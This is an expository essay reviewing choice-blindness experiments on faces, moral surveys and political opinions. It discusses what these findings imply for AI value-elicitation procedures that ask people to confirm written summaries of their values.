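# Choice Blindness in Moral Attitudes, and What It Means for Claims That People Endorse an AI's Values

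## Choice blindness and the practice of showing people their own views

Choice blindness is a person's failure to object when someone shows them, as their own, a choice or answer that they did not give. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005, after an experiment with photographs of faces. Researchers have since reported it with sounds, smells, tastes, and moral and political opinions. The effect matters for any practice that relies on people recognising their own views when they read them. For example, AI researchers who want a system to act on people's values may collect those values, write them up, and ask the same people whether the write-up is right.

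### The experiment with faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) told 120 participants that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two greyscale photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then put the photographs face down, slid one across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

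Each participant judged 15 pairs of faces. On the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter used a magician's double-card trick. A copy of the other face was hidden behind each photograph, and the experimenter passed the hidden card across the table, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. Trials like these, in which the researcher secretly changes the answer returned to the participant, are called manipulated trials. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not changed, which gave the researchers a comparison.

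A detection counts as concurrent if the participant says immediately that the photograph is the wrong one, or gives any other sign of noticing that something is wrong. The researchers excluded two people who saw through the card trick because the experimenter fumbled it. Participants concurrently detected 46 of the remaining 354 manipulated trials, or 13%.

Retrospective detection is detection that participants report only afterwards, usually in the debriefing. The interviewer first asked what they had thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd, then described the switch and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes went through their photographs and picked out the ones they suspected. The researchers counted a trial as detected if the participant picked the right photograph, and a broader category included trials where the participant also picked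 photographs that had not been switched. All forms of detection together came to no more than 26% of manipulated trials. Johansson and colleagues give that total rather than a separate retrospective rate, but subtracting the trials detected at the time leaves about 13 percentage points at most for retrospective detection.

The other manipulated trials, roughly three in four, count as acceptance because they showed no sign of detection by the study's own criteria. Acceptance describes behaviour, so a participant who noticed the switch but kept quiet about it (covert detection) would count as accepting.

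Time pressure explains little of this. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to choose. Those without a time limit detected more switches, but even with clearly dissimilar faces they caught no more than 27% concurrently. Across all conditions, the similarity of the two faces made no difference to detection. Inattention to the pictures does not seem to be the reason either. In an earlier computer version with 18 participants, an eye-tracker confirmed that people looked at the faces both before and after choosing, yet they missed 63% of the switches.

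The researchers have "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if asked to look for them. So the finding applies to people who have no reason to check their answers, and most people answer most questions that way. When the interviewer described the switch as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have caught it.

Measured detection rates depend a good deal on how people are asked afterwards. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), 87 German school students chose on a computer between pairs of items such as classroom chairs and T-shirts, and were then shown the chair they had rejected. About one student in ten wrote anything at the time that showed they had noticed. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half identified the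 switch. But the questionnaire also told them that some participants' choices had been manipulated, and asked which group they thought they were in. Some of the increase may come from students who had noticed but not said so, and some may come from students who became suspicious only because of the question.

The same study partly addresses the objection that nobody cares much about photographs of strangers. Sauerland and colleagues told one group of students that their headmaster wanted to act on their preferences, and did not tell the other group this. Concurrent detection rates were 11.1% and 9.5%, respectively. With about forty students in each group and a single switched item, the study could have detected only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that stakes make no difference.

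### Explaining a choice one did not make

The participants in the 2005 experiment accepted the wrong photograph and gave reasons for having chosen it. Independent raters scored these explanations and those from unmanipulated trials for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which were which, and found no difference. Participants questioned their own motives more often on manipulated trials, but did so in only 5% of the explanations from those trials.

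Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. The researchers give the example of someone who picked a blonde woman and then says they chose her for her dark hair, which cannot have been the reason for the original choice. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for a choice or view that one did not express. Sincerity distinguishes it from lying, but a transcript cannot prove that a speaker was sincere. Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph they now held. Many more were too general to assign to either face.

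Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, tested a new sample of 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the switches. The researchers compared 163 explanations from manipulated trials with 228 ordinary ones, using word counts and a statistical technique that measures how similar texts are by the words they share. They found very few differences. But two explanations can sound alike even if only one is accurate, since people can give a reason such as nice eyes for liking almost any face. The similarity therefore does not establish that ordinary explanations are confabulations too, a possibility the 2005 paper raises as a "radical reading".

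The radical reading predates the 2006 paper, whose title alludes to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They argued that people asked for reasons rely instead on a theory of what would plausibly lead someone to judge that way, and are right when the theory happens to fit. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could never be accurate about their reasons.

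They also recount an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) on a topic closer to moral opinion. Small groups of high school students who shared a view on busing, the transport of pupils between schools to achieve racial integration, discussed it with a planted student who argued the other side. The planted student persuaded most of those who favoured busing to oppose it. When asked to recall their original views, these students remembered having been, on average, against busing, even though the researchers had reminded them that their original answers were on file and would be checked.

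More recent work has found more accurate self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each with nine varying attributes. Participants reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all of their choices, which suggests that they were drawing on something other than inference from their own behaviour. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reassessment of the stockings case, raises a philosophical objection by distinguishing a mental process from its causes. On this view, the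 position of a pair of stockings is a cause of the decision, and introspection was never supposed to reveal causes of that sort.

These results are compatible. Someone who has made a hundred decisions over a fixed list of attributes has had much more opportunity to learn what they care about than a shopper choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support, which would fit this pattern.

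Choice blindness adds something that both sides of the dispute lacked. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked and were wrong only about why, whereas people in the faces experiment accepted a false record of the choice itself. Because the researchers know exactly what each participant chose, they can sometimes show that a particular reason a person gave is untrue. Nisbett and Wilson mostly had to infer error from the behaviour of groups.

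### Writing up a person's values and asking for confirmation

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, so it needs some account of what those values are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that instructions, stated intentions and observed preferences are not enough by themselves, and that a better target is a set of principles that people with different beliefs would widely endorse. But people's answers about their values conflict, both between people and within one person. Someone may hold a rule and then reject what it implies in the next case.

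Moral philosophy has a standard method for this situation, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in light of relevant argument and theory. A person starts with judgments they hold with some confidence about particular cases, then looks for principles that would account for them. Where the two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and any principle or judgment is open to revision. The person reaches equilibrium when their principles and judgments agree. The "wide" version also requires weighing rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls did not assume that anyone ever reaches a final equilibrium, or that only one exists.

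Reflective equilibrium appeals to people who build AI systems. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on a moral-judgment model called Delphi, draws on the method to argue that contradictory moral inputs can in principle yield consistent outputs, but grants that Delphi does not resolve contradictions in the way the philosophers require. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the analogy to the whole of training. The text a model first learns from corresponds to initial judgments, human feedback filters them, and the model's settled behaviour corresponds to moral principles. On this account the adjustment happens inside the model, and the people whose opinions went into the text need not have adjusted anything.

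A procedure that keeps the person involved would run roughly as follows.

1. The person states some general principles and judges a number of particular cases.
2. Researchers, or a language model working for them, look for places where the principles and the judgments conflict.
3. A researcher or a model writes a reconciled position, which is a statement that fits the person's principles together with their judgments where the two had conflicted.
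4. The person reads the statement and says whether it represents their view.
5. Developers use the confirmed statement as training material, for instance as a rule against which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers.

Parts of this already exist as proposals. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes collecting questions that people might put to an AI system, consulting experts on what matters in them, having a language model generate variations, and inviting the public to judge and improve the cases, which can then serve as precedents for acceptable behaviour. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could compare principles, produce counterexamples, find inconsistent judgments and restate a conflict from several perspectives, but warns that fluency does not prove moral reliability. Later systems for getting people to state their values, known as value elicitation,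 differ in which of these steps they include and in who does the writing.

In an invented case, a hospital volunteer says that lying is always wrong, but then judges that a nurse did nothing wrong in telling a confused old man that his late wife was on her way. A language model flags the conflict and drafts a position for her, that lying is wrong unless the listener can no longer make use of the truth and the lie spares him distress. She reads it and agrees that this is what she thinks. But the model could have removed the conflict equally well by keeping her rule and saying that the nurse did wrong, though forgivably. It had chosen to revise her principle rather than her judgment of the nurse before she saw any draft.

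The developers hope they have obtained her reflective endorsement, meaning that she holds the value after considering it and the alternatives, and has not merely failed to object to it. This differs from reflective equilibrium, which is a fit between principles and judgments. A capable writer can produce that fit on paper for someone who has thought about neither, but only the person herself can endorse a value. The difference between endorsing a value and not objecting to it matters for the ethics as well as the psychology, since most people who lived alongside many of history's serious injustices did not object to them.

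The faces experiment is only a partial match for the volunteer's situation. The experimenter in Lund treated the photograph as the participant's choice and asked for the reasons behind it, whereas a confirmation step asks the volunteer openly whether the position is hers, which gives her a reason to check. But the participants had made a definite choice seconds earlier and could have compared the card with it. The volunteer has nothing so definite to compare with, because a reconciled position has to depart from something she said. She would also be judging a moral claim rather than a face, although in 2012 researchers from the same laboratory used a similar trick on people's answers to a moral survey.

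If people will confirm positions that are not theirs, it is unclear what their confirmation shows. In the volunteer's case, the question is whether she would also have said yes to the other draft if the model had given her that one.

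## The moral survey whose answers were secretly reversed

The hospital volunteer might have confirmed a draft that contradicted the one she was given. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested something similar with passers-by in a park. They asked people to fill in a survey of moral opinions, secretly reversed the meaning of some answers, and then asked them to explain those answers.

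After the Lund group published its second paper on faces in 2006, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people are unlikely to care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. They said a demonstration with moral decisions would be convincing, because people presumably make fewer mistakes about those and are less prone to confabulate about them. Strandberg (2020) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, that the group designed the moral survey to meet this challenge.

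### How the survey reversed people's answers

The researchers recruited 160 volunteers (100 women) aged 17 to 69, with an average age of about 30. Each volunteer rated 12 statements on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), where 5 was neutral.

In one condition, 81 volunteers rated abstract moral principles adapted from an existing ethics questionnaire. In the other, 79 rated concrete versions of those principles, based on issues that the Swedish media were debating at the time. Hall and colleagues expected people to notice fewer reversals among the abstract principles, because abstract statements leave more room for exceptions. They prepared reversed versions of four statements in each condition.

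| Theme | Abstract principle | Current issue |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and welfare | Whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, or less | Whether large-scale state surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden or permitted |
| Harm to the innocent | Whether an action that might harm innocent people can be permissible | Whether Israel's violence in its conflict with Hamas was defensible or reprehensible, given the civilian casualties |
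| Differences between societies | Whether what is morally permissible ought to be similar across societies or to vary | Whether buying sex is defensible or reprehensible where prostitution is legal and regulated |
| Rules and consequences | Whether being moral means following society's rules or weighing consequences | Whether harbouring immigrants who are due for deportation is deplorable or commendable |

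The survey had two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, a lightly glued slip of paper showed the original statements and covered reversed versions printed underneath. After rating the first page, participants folded it over the back of the clipboard to rate the second, and the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there. When they turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, and they saw the reversed statements next to their own unchanged ratings.

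Strandberg traces the method to a stage routine called "out to lunch", in which a spectator's own note changes while in the spectator's pocket. The group tried tiny magnets, vanishing ink and a pen concealed in a fake thumb before choosing the glued slip. Because the experimenter never touched the answers, participants had no reason to suspect interference. The clipboard also let the researchers work outdoors and reach a wider range of people than university students.

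The experimenter then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were manipulated trials. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the answer as a question, such as "so you do agree that...?" or "so you don't agree that...?", followed by the statement. Hall and colleagues did this so that nobody would misunderstand what a rating implied. Because participants read the words aloud before the experimenter asked whether they agreed, the survey is also a closer match than the faces experiment for a procedure that asks people to confirm a written position.

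Suppose someone marks 8 next to the statement that surveillance ought to be forbidden. When she turns back to the page, the statement says that surveillance ought to be permitted, and her 8 is still beside it. That is equivalent to a 2 on the original statement, so her recorded opinion has moved by 6 points. In general, a rating of r becomes the equivalent of 10 − r and moves by 2 × |r − 5| points. A 9 moves by 8 points and a 6 by 2. A 5 does not move, so the researchers excluded the 36 manipulated trials with neutral ratings. They also excluded 13 trials on which the trick failed, which left 271 of the original 320.

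The formula treats each pair of statements as exact opposites, but some are not. Someone may think that harbouring a person who is due for deportation is neither deplorable nor commendable. He could mark 2 for "deplorable" and later accept a 2 for "commendable" without contradicting himself. The same is true of someone who thinks that personal integrity and welfare matter equally. This affects only people who disagreed with the original statement, since nobody can consistently agree with both versions. Hall and colleagues found no difference in acceptance between individual statements, which suggests that the looser pairs are not responsible for the result. But each statement supplied only about 34 trials on average, so they would have missed any but a large difference.

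### How many reversals people noticed

Signs of concurrent detection included participants changing their rating or saying they must have misunderstood the question the first time. Most of those who noticed moved their rating immediately to the mirror-image number, although in 10% of these trials they chose another number.

The debriefing was much the same as in the faces experiment, except that the researchers showed participants how the slip worked before asking whether they had suspected anything like it. Anyone who reported a suspicion had to point out the altered statements.

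The researchers also tried to make it easy to object. They told participants that there was no time limit, that they had no moral or political agenda, and that they would not judge or dispute anyone's opinions. People are used to ticking the wrong box on a form, so participants had a ready excuse for changing an answer. Those who noticed a reversal generally blamed themselves for misreading or for marking the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected the survey. Hall and colleagues think it highly unlikely that many participants noticed and kept quiet, because those who had accepted reversals seemed surprised and curious in the debriefing, but this is the researchers' impression and was not measured.

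The table gives the share of manipulated trials on which participants detected the reversal.

| Condition | Concurrent | Retrospective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Both | 41.3% | 4.4% | 47.2% |

The bottom row does not quite add up, since 41.3 and 4.4 make 45.7. Hall and colleagues also give the retrospective rate for principles as 8% in their text and 10.6% in their table. They mention once, without explanation, another kind of correction, in which the participant reinterpreted the statement. This may explain both discrepancies, since four such trials, all among the principles, would reconcile the figures. The discrepancies are too small to affect the main result, that participants accepted a little over half of the reversals.

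Moore and Haggard were partly right. People noticed about 47% of reversed moral answers, compared with at most 26% of switched faces in the 2005 experiment. But participants in the moral survey also read a sentence aloud and heard it restated, which gave them more chances to catch the change than a glance at a photograph. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from people caring more about morality.

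Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. This is higher than the 53% of trials in which participants accepted the reversal, because most people had two chances to miss a change. If each person had an independent 53% chance of accepting each reversal, about 78% (1 − 0.47²) would accept at least one. Excluded trials left up to 49 people with only one usable reversal, which lowers the expected figure to about 70%, almost the same as the observed 69%.

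The 69% is the share of participants who accepted at least one reversal, not the share who are blind to their own moral views. Participants accepted about 143 reversals in total, and about 110 people accepted at least one, so only about 33 people, a fifth of the sample, accepted both. The other 77 or so accepted exactly one. Even if all 49 excluded trials came from this group, at least 28 people must have corrected one reversal and accepted the other. The same person could notice one reversal and miss the other, so the sample does not seem to divide into people who notice and people who do not.

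### Which views were harder to reverse

The further a rating was from neutral, the more likely the participant was to notice the reversal. The correlation was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. Even so, participants missed 31.4% of the reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

On the trials that participants accepted, the average rating was 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the side of the scale, so the reversal had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Hall and colleagues take this as evidence that participants cared about the issues whose reversal they missed. That conclusion may be too strong. A rating of 7.2 shows that a person leans towards a view, but people can lean towards views they have barely thought about. The average does rule out the possibility that people accepted only reversals of nearly neutral answers.

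The design also can't separate two explanations for why people noticed reversals of strong views more often. Reversing an extreme rating moved it further than reversing a moderate one, so participants may have noticed because they held the view strongly or because the change was larger. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, later separated the two using political statements. Their 118 participants marked their agreement on a line from 0 to 100 on a tablet, and the software moved some marks to a random point on the opposite side of the midpoint. The strength of the original rating strongly predicted whether participants corrected the change, whereas the distance the mark had moved past the midpoint had a smaller and uncertain effect. If the same is true of moral statements,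 stronger answers are harder to reverse without people correcting them, and not only because the change is larger.

People's descriptions of their own convictions were much less informative. In the moral survey, participants rated how strong their moral opinions were in general, and this did not correlate with how often they corrected reversals. Neither did age, gender or the time they spent on the questionnaire. The general question may not have captured how strongly they held a particular view, such as one on surveillance. Strandberg and colleagues asked how important each political issue was to the participant and how confident they were about it, and neither answer reliably predicted correction once the rating itself was taken into account. Asking people how sure they are of a position would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they would notice its reversal.

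Political activity may have affected detection. Among participants who described themselves as politically active, those in the current-issues condition concurrently detected more reversals than those in the principles condition. After allowing for this, Hall and colleagues found no difference in concurrent detection between the two conditions. They conclude that abstraction does not affect choice blindness except among people directly involved in the debates. This is plausible, since a campaigner has probably defended her position many times, but the evidence is weak. The reported statistics imply that the comparison used only about 78 observations. Strandberg and colleagues note that a 2018 study by the same group did not find the effect, and their own estimate for political involvement was too uncertain to confirm the effect or rule it out.

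### What people said in defence of the reversed answers

A participant who says "yes, I agree" to a reversed statement may still think it has its original wording, or may go on to give reasons for their original view. Hall and colleagues therefore analysed participants' explanations of their answers.

All but 18 participants let the researchers record them. The researchers transcribed the recordings and removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of the rating's direction. Three independent raters then read the explanations from unmanipulated trials and from manipulated trials that participants had accepted, without knowing the participants' original positions. They judged how strongly each explanation supported or opposed the statement on the survey's 9-point scale.

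The raters agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.70 on unmanipulated trials and 0.77 on manipulated ones. On unmanipulated trials, their judgments of the explanations correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.59. On manipulated trials, their judgments correlated with the reversed ratings at 0.71. So people's arguments for answers they had never given fitted those answers at least as well as their other arguments fitted their real answers.

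Both the direction and the strength of people's arguments matched the reversed rating. Among those who missed the reversal, people with mild ratings tended to argue mildly for the opposite view, while people with extreme ratings argued for it more strongly. Someone who had marked 9 for forbidding surveillance and missed the change would tend to argue firmly for permitting it.

Hall and colleagues also sorted the explanations into three groups. An explanation counted as supporting the original position if all three raters placed it on the side of the participant's original answer, as reversed if all three placed it on the opposite side, and as indeterminate if the raters disagreed. Most explanations from unmanipulated trials supported the original position, while in manipulated trials the proportions were nearly reversed. At least once, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite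 of their original view. Since 69% accepted at least one reversal, roughly three in four of those who did so also argued clearly for the other side.

This largely rules out careless reading of the changed statement. If people had assumed that the page still said "forbidden", they would have explained why surveillance ought to be forbidden. They must have taken in the new wording to argue for it, but they did not notice that it conflicted with the answer they had given a few minutes earlier.

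The moral arguments are also better evidence than the explanations in the faces experiment, because many of those explanations would have suited either photograph, whereas an argument for allowing mass surveillance cannot also be an argument for banning it. When nobody had changed their answers, people usually argued for the side they had chosen, which would not have happened if they had been answering at random from the start.

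### Whether the attitudes or the scales are at fault

Hall and colleagues see two obvious explanations of the result and find both unattractive. One is that a view someone will reverse within minutes was never a real attitude. Choice blindness would then be a test of attitudes, and only answers that people defended against reversal would count.

Hall and colleagues object that this would disqualify far too much. They had chosen issues that were prominent in Swedish public debate, and they did not want to conclude that half the population has no articulate attitudes about them. Researchers and companies also survey people about much less engaging matters, such as nasal decongestants, and those surveys would presumably fare worse on the same test. Some of Hall and colleagues' own published work would be at risk too. These consequences would be unwelcome, but they are not evidence that survey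 answers reflect settled views.

The other explanation is that the 9-point scale failed to capture participants' true attitudes, so their original ratings were mistaken. Hall and colleagues reply that someone would then have to persuade the participants of this, and they often argued very convincingly for the reversed rating. They add that their survey was typical, and that researchers routinely draw conclusions from differences much smaller than 4.4 points on a 9-point scale. If the scale is meaningless here, it is hard to see why it would be meaningful elsewhere.

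Hall and colleagues prefer to see the participants as flexible. Many of the issues are complicated, and it might be odd for a passer-by to hold an extreme and unshakeable opinion about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Even basic principles may be hard to apply rigidly. The experimenters stayed neutral and offered no arguments, so the participants supplied all the reasons for the reversed view themselves. On this reading, the survey brought out their ability to see the other side. *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, Corbyn's news report for *Nature*, includes Hall's complaint that ordinary questionnaires miss much of the complexity in people's attitudes. The flexibility reading then sounds like a more sympathetic version of the complaint about scales. Someone who sees merit on both sides has to mark a single number, which leaves out the half of their opinion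 that they later use to defend the reversed answer.

Flexibility explains the moderate ratings better than the extreme ones. A person who marks 6 or 7 may well have sympathy for the other side. That is harder to say of someone who completely agrees with a statement and then argues strongly against it, though they too may know the opposing arguments. Being able to argue for a view is also different from being open to changing one's mind. People who are open-minded in the usual sense change their views in response to reasons, and they generally know they have changed them. The participants had been given no reasons, and the ones who accepted a reversal thought they were explaining what they had believed all along.

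If Hall and colleagues are right about how flexible moral attitudes are, the volunteer's agreement with the reconciled position would be some evidence that she could defend it. But she might also have been able to defend the draft she never saw, so her agreement would be little evidence of which one she preferred.

The result also creates a problem for theories that attribute moral judgment to quick intuitions, with reasons added afterwards. People's readiness to produce reasons for the reversed view fits such theories, but if intuition were doing the work, the reversed statement ought to have felt wrong, a puzzle that researchers take up in *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*

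### What the survey could not establish

The 160 volunteers were people in a park who agreed to answer a survey about morality, and many were young. The survey covered issues under public debate in Sweden. Corbyn quotes the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who praised the experiment as careful but wanted to see it repeated with more varied participants and with views that guide everyday behaviour, such as opinions on eating meat. Someone who has been vegetarian for ten years is reminded of her position every day, but most people have no such reminder of their position on email surveillance.

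People often fail to act on the attitudes they report, and Hall and colleagues suggest that the answers people fail to defend may be the ones that predict behaviour badly. If so, one session with a reversed survey could identify the unreliable answers without tracking what participants do afterwards. They also suggest varying the size of the alteration to find the smallest change that matters enough for a person to notice. The 2012 study tested neither idea, since it did not measure behaviour and it reversed answers completely. It therefore cannot show whether people would notice a subtler change, such as an added exception to a principle. A reconciled position is more likely to differ from someone's view in this way than to state the exact opposite.

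The participants never saw the two versions of a statement side by side. Someone who argued for permitting surveillance might have picked the original wording immediately if the experimenter had shown her both and asked which one she meant. The survey shows how people respond to a single statement presented as their own answer, but not how well they would choose between alternatives.

The researchers did not ask for participants' opinions again later. Someone who defended the reversed view may have kept it, or may have returned to the old one as soon as the conversation ended. Hall and colleagues speculate that the reversed attitudes might have lasted without the debriefing, but their experiment cannot support this, since they told every participant about the trick at the end. *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change?*, Hall's final report on a later research grant, describes an experiment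 with political statements that measured people's attitudes again after a week.

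## Reversed answers on politics and religion, and whether the new view lasts

The 2012 moral survey by Hall and colleagues left open whether a reversed answer affects what a person later thinks or does. Elections can help test this, because someone who has just argued for lower taxes and private hospitals might also change how she plans to vote. Researchers have since repeated the trick before elections in Sweden, Argentina and the United States, and with religious beliefs. People accepted altered answers on all these subjects, but did not always change their votes to match.

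### Voting intentions in Sweden and Argentina

For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues questioned 160 people in Malmö and Lund in the final month of the 2010 Swedish general election campaign. The contest was between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from certain support for one coalition to certain support for the other, with undecided in the middle. They then rated 12 statements on issues that divided the coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol taxes.

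While the participant wrote, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of ratings on a strip of paper with glue on the back, and later stuck it over the participant's own. The experimenter altered enough answers to make the form as a whole favour the coalition the participant opposed. This meant changing an average of 6.8 of the 12 answers, each by about 36 mm on a 100 mm scale.

The 113 people in the manipulated group explained about four altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. The experimenter then laid a colour-coded sheet over the form and counted with the participant how many answers favoured each side. For 92% of the group, the total contradicted their original voting intention (or, if they had been undecided, their original answers), and all of them accepted the total as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards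 the coalition that the altered form favoured. In a control group of 47 people with unaltered answers, it moved 1.7 mm.

The researchers report that 48% of the manipulated group were willing to consider changing coalition, compared with about 10% of voters in the polls. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who went from undecided to a definite preference. Together, these initially undecided people made up about 18% of the group, already more than the share of the electorate that the polls counted as open to a switch. The clearest movers were the 19% who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and the 10% who crossed from one coalition to the other. Even 10% is a lot for one conversation, late in a campaign, with an experimenter who offered no arguments. But the researchers revealed the trick immediately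 afterwards, so they could not find out whether the shift would have lasted or affected anyone's vote.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure in Buenos Aires in the week before the 2015 presidential run-off, with three trained magicians as experimenters. The 56 participants detected 40% of 131 manipulated trials. As in Sweden, the experimenters added up the altered answers and showed participants that the total favoured the other candidate. None of the participants who had named a candidate at the start changed their vote. If one in ten voters had been willing to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of finding none in a sample this size would be less than 1%.

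Rieznik and colleagues also ran an online version, which 3,106 people completed (2,472 in a treatment group and 634 in a control group). Participants rated 12 statements from 0 (absolutely disagree) to 100 (absolutely agree), and the software then showed them four of their answers again, one at a time. For the treatment group, the software altered the second and fourth of these. Answers above 50 became 40 and answers below 50 became 60, so someone who had completely agreed with a statement saw a record of slight disagreement.

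At the end, the researchers falsely told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions to be closer to those of the candidate they did not plan to vote for, using terms such as "machine learning" to make the claim sound scientific. In the treatment group, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24). The data are compatible with a true effect between slightly below zero and just under 3 percentage points. Rieznik and colleagues do not say that they withheld the algorithm's verdict from the control group. If both groups saw it, the comparison measures only the added effect of the altered answers.

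One possible reason the Swedes shifted and the Argentines did not is that the researchers measured different things. The Swedish participants marked a line, so a small loss of enthusiasm counted as movement, and they could move to the undecided point in the middle. The Argentine participants chose one of two candidates or a blank or contested ballot, so only a complete change of mind would register. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 10% of the Swedish group switched sides completely.

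The online alterations were also weaker. They changed two answers rather than about seven and always produced a mild opinion. Online participants also could not check the resulting verdict, whereas the Swedish participants had watched the experimenter count their answers. These differences may explain the online result, but the street version in Buenos Aires copied the Swedish method closely and still changed no votes.

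Rieznik and colleagues' participants said that strong feelings kept them from voting for the other side, or that the questions had missed what they really cared about. Peronism and its opponents had been in open conflict for years, and the questionnaire covered support for the sitting president rather than party programmes. In Sweden, about half of the people whose voting intention did not change also cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Voters in both countries therefore seem to have defended their choice in the same way. This defence may have been more common in Argentina, though neither group of researchers tested that explanation.

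If this is right, someone can accept a false record of their views on a dozen issues without drawing the obvious conclusion about how to vote, because their vote also depends on loyalties that the questionnaire did not cover. This also limits how well the principles someone has confirmed can predict their decisions.

### How often people correct answers that nobody changed

The online experiment in Argentina is also useful for measuring detection, because participants could ask to change any of the four answers they saw, including the unaltered ones. They asked to change 45% of the 4,848 altered answers. They also asked to change about 7% of the unaltered ones, either because they had changed their minds or because they were answering carelessly.

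The 7% is a baseline that most choice blindness studies lack. Some of the people who asked to change an altered answer would have asked to change a true one as well. If participants who missed the alteration asked for changes at that 7% rate, about 41% of altered answers were detected, since 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.07) is about 0.45. The correction is small here, but it would matter more in a study with a low detection rate.

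The percentages that Rieznik and colleagues give for individual people are less reliable than their detection rates per altered answer. They report that 74% of the treatment group detected at least one alteration and 36% detected neither, but these figures should add up to 100%. The rates per altered answer may still be slightly too low, because 33% of the treatment group dropped out before the end, compared with 27% of the control group, and some may have left because the answers looked wrong to them.

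People noticed changes most often on the issues that defined their side. Supporters of the governing party were best at catching altered answers about welfare programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition supporters were better at catching those about government corruption. Detection also rose with the strength of the original answer, starting at about 25% for weak opinions. This fits the moral survey's finding that extreme answers are harder to reverse. A person may therefore hold some political views firmly while letting others change without protest.

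Participants also rated their confidence in each answer they saw, before the software asked whether they wanted to change it. Of the 816 people who let both altered answers stand, 60% were less confident in both of them than in either true answer. If the four ratings had fallen in random order, this would have happened one time in six. Some of the gap could arise because every altered answer was a mild opinion, and people are less sure of mild opinions. Rieznik and colleagues therefore compared the altered answers that people had accepted with true answers that were about equally mild. Average confidence was still lower for the altered answers, at 74.2 out of 100 compared with 80.4 for the true ones.

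The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception", though lower confidence would also fit people who noticed something and didn't mention it. Either way, the drop is too small to identify a false answer from one person's confidence rating. A rating of 74 is high, and many people would give it to an opinion they really held.

### Opinions moved to the middle, and reversed religious beliefs

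The moral survey also left open whether people would notice a change smaller than a full reversal. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tested this by moving people's strong opinions towards the middle of the scale. In the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 qualities, such as experience and trustworthiness, by marking a line with one candidate at each end. The analysis included 122 people. For the 69 in the experimental group, the experimenter used a glued strip to move an average of 8.5 answers closer to the midpoint.

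Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. One man had placed his mark for experience 94% of the way towards Clinton, and the experimenter moved it to 59%. He explained that both candidates were experienced, Trump in business and Clinton in office.

The experimenters then told participants that most of their answers fell into an "open-minded" category and asked why this might be. Two judges assessed the replies and concluded that 94% of the experimental group justified their false scores, compared with 90% of the control group, who were explaining their true scores. A reader could not have told from the explanations which scores were real.

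The label probably helped. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy" or "flip-flopping". Most people like to think of themselves as open-minded, and the same preference may make them more willing to accept a draft that presents their principles as balanced and thoughtful.

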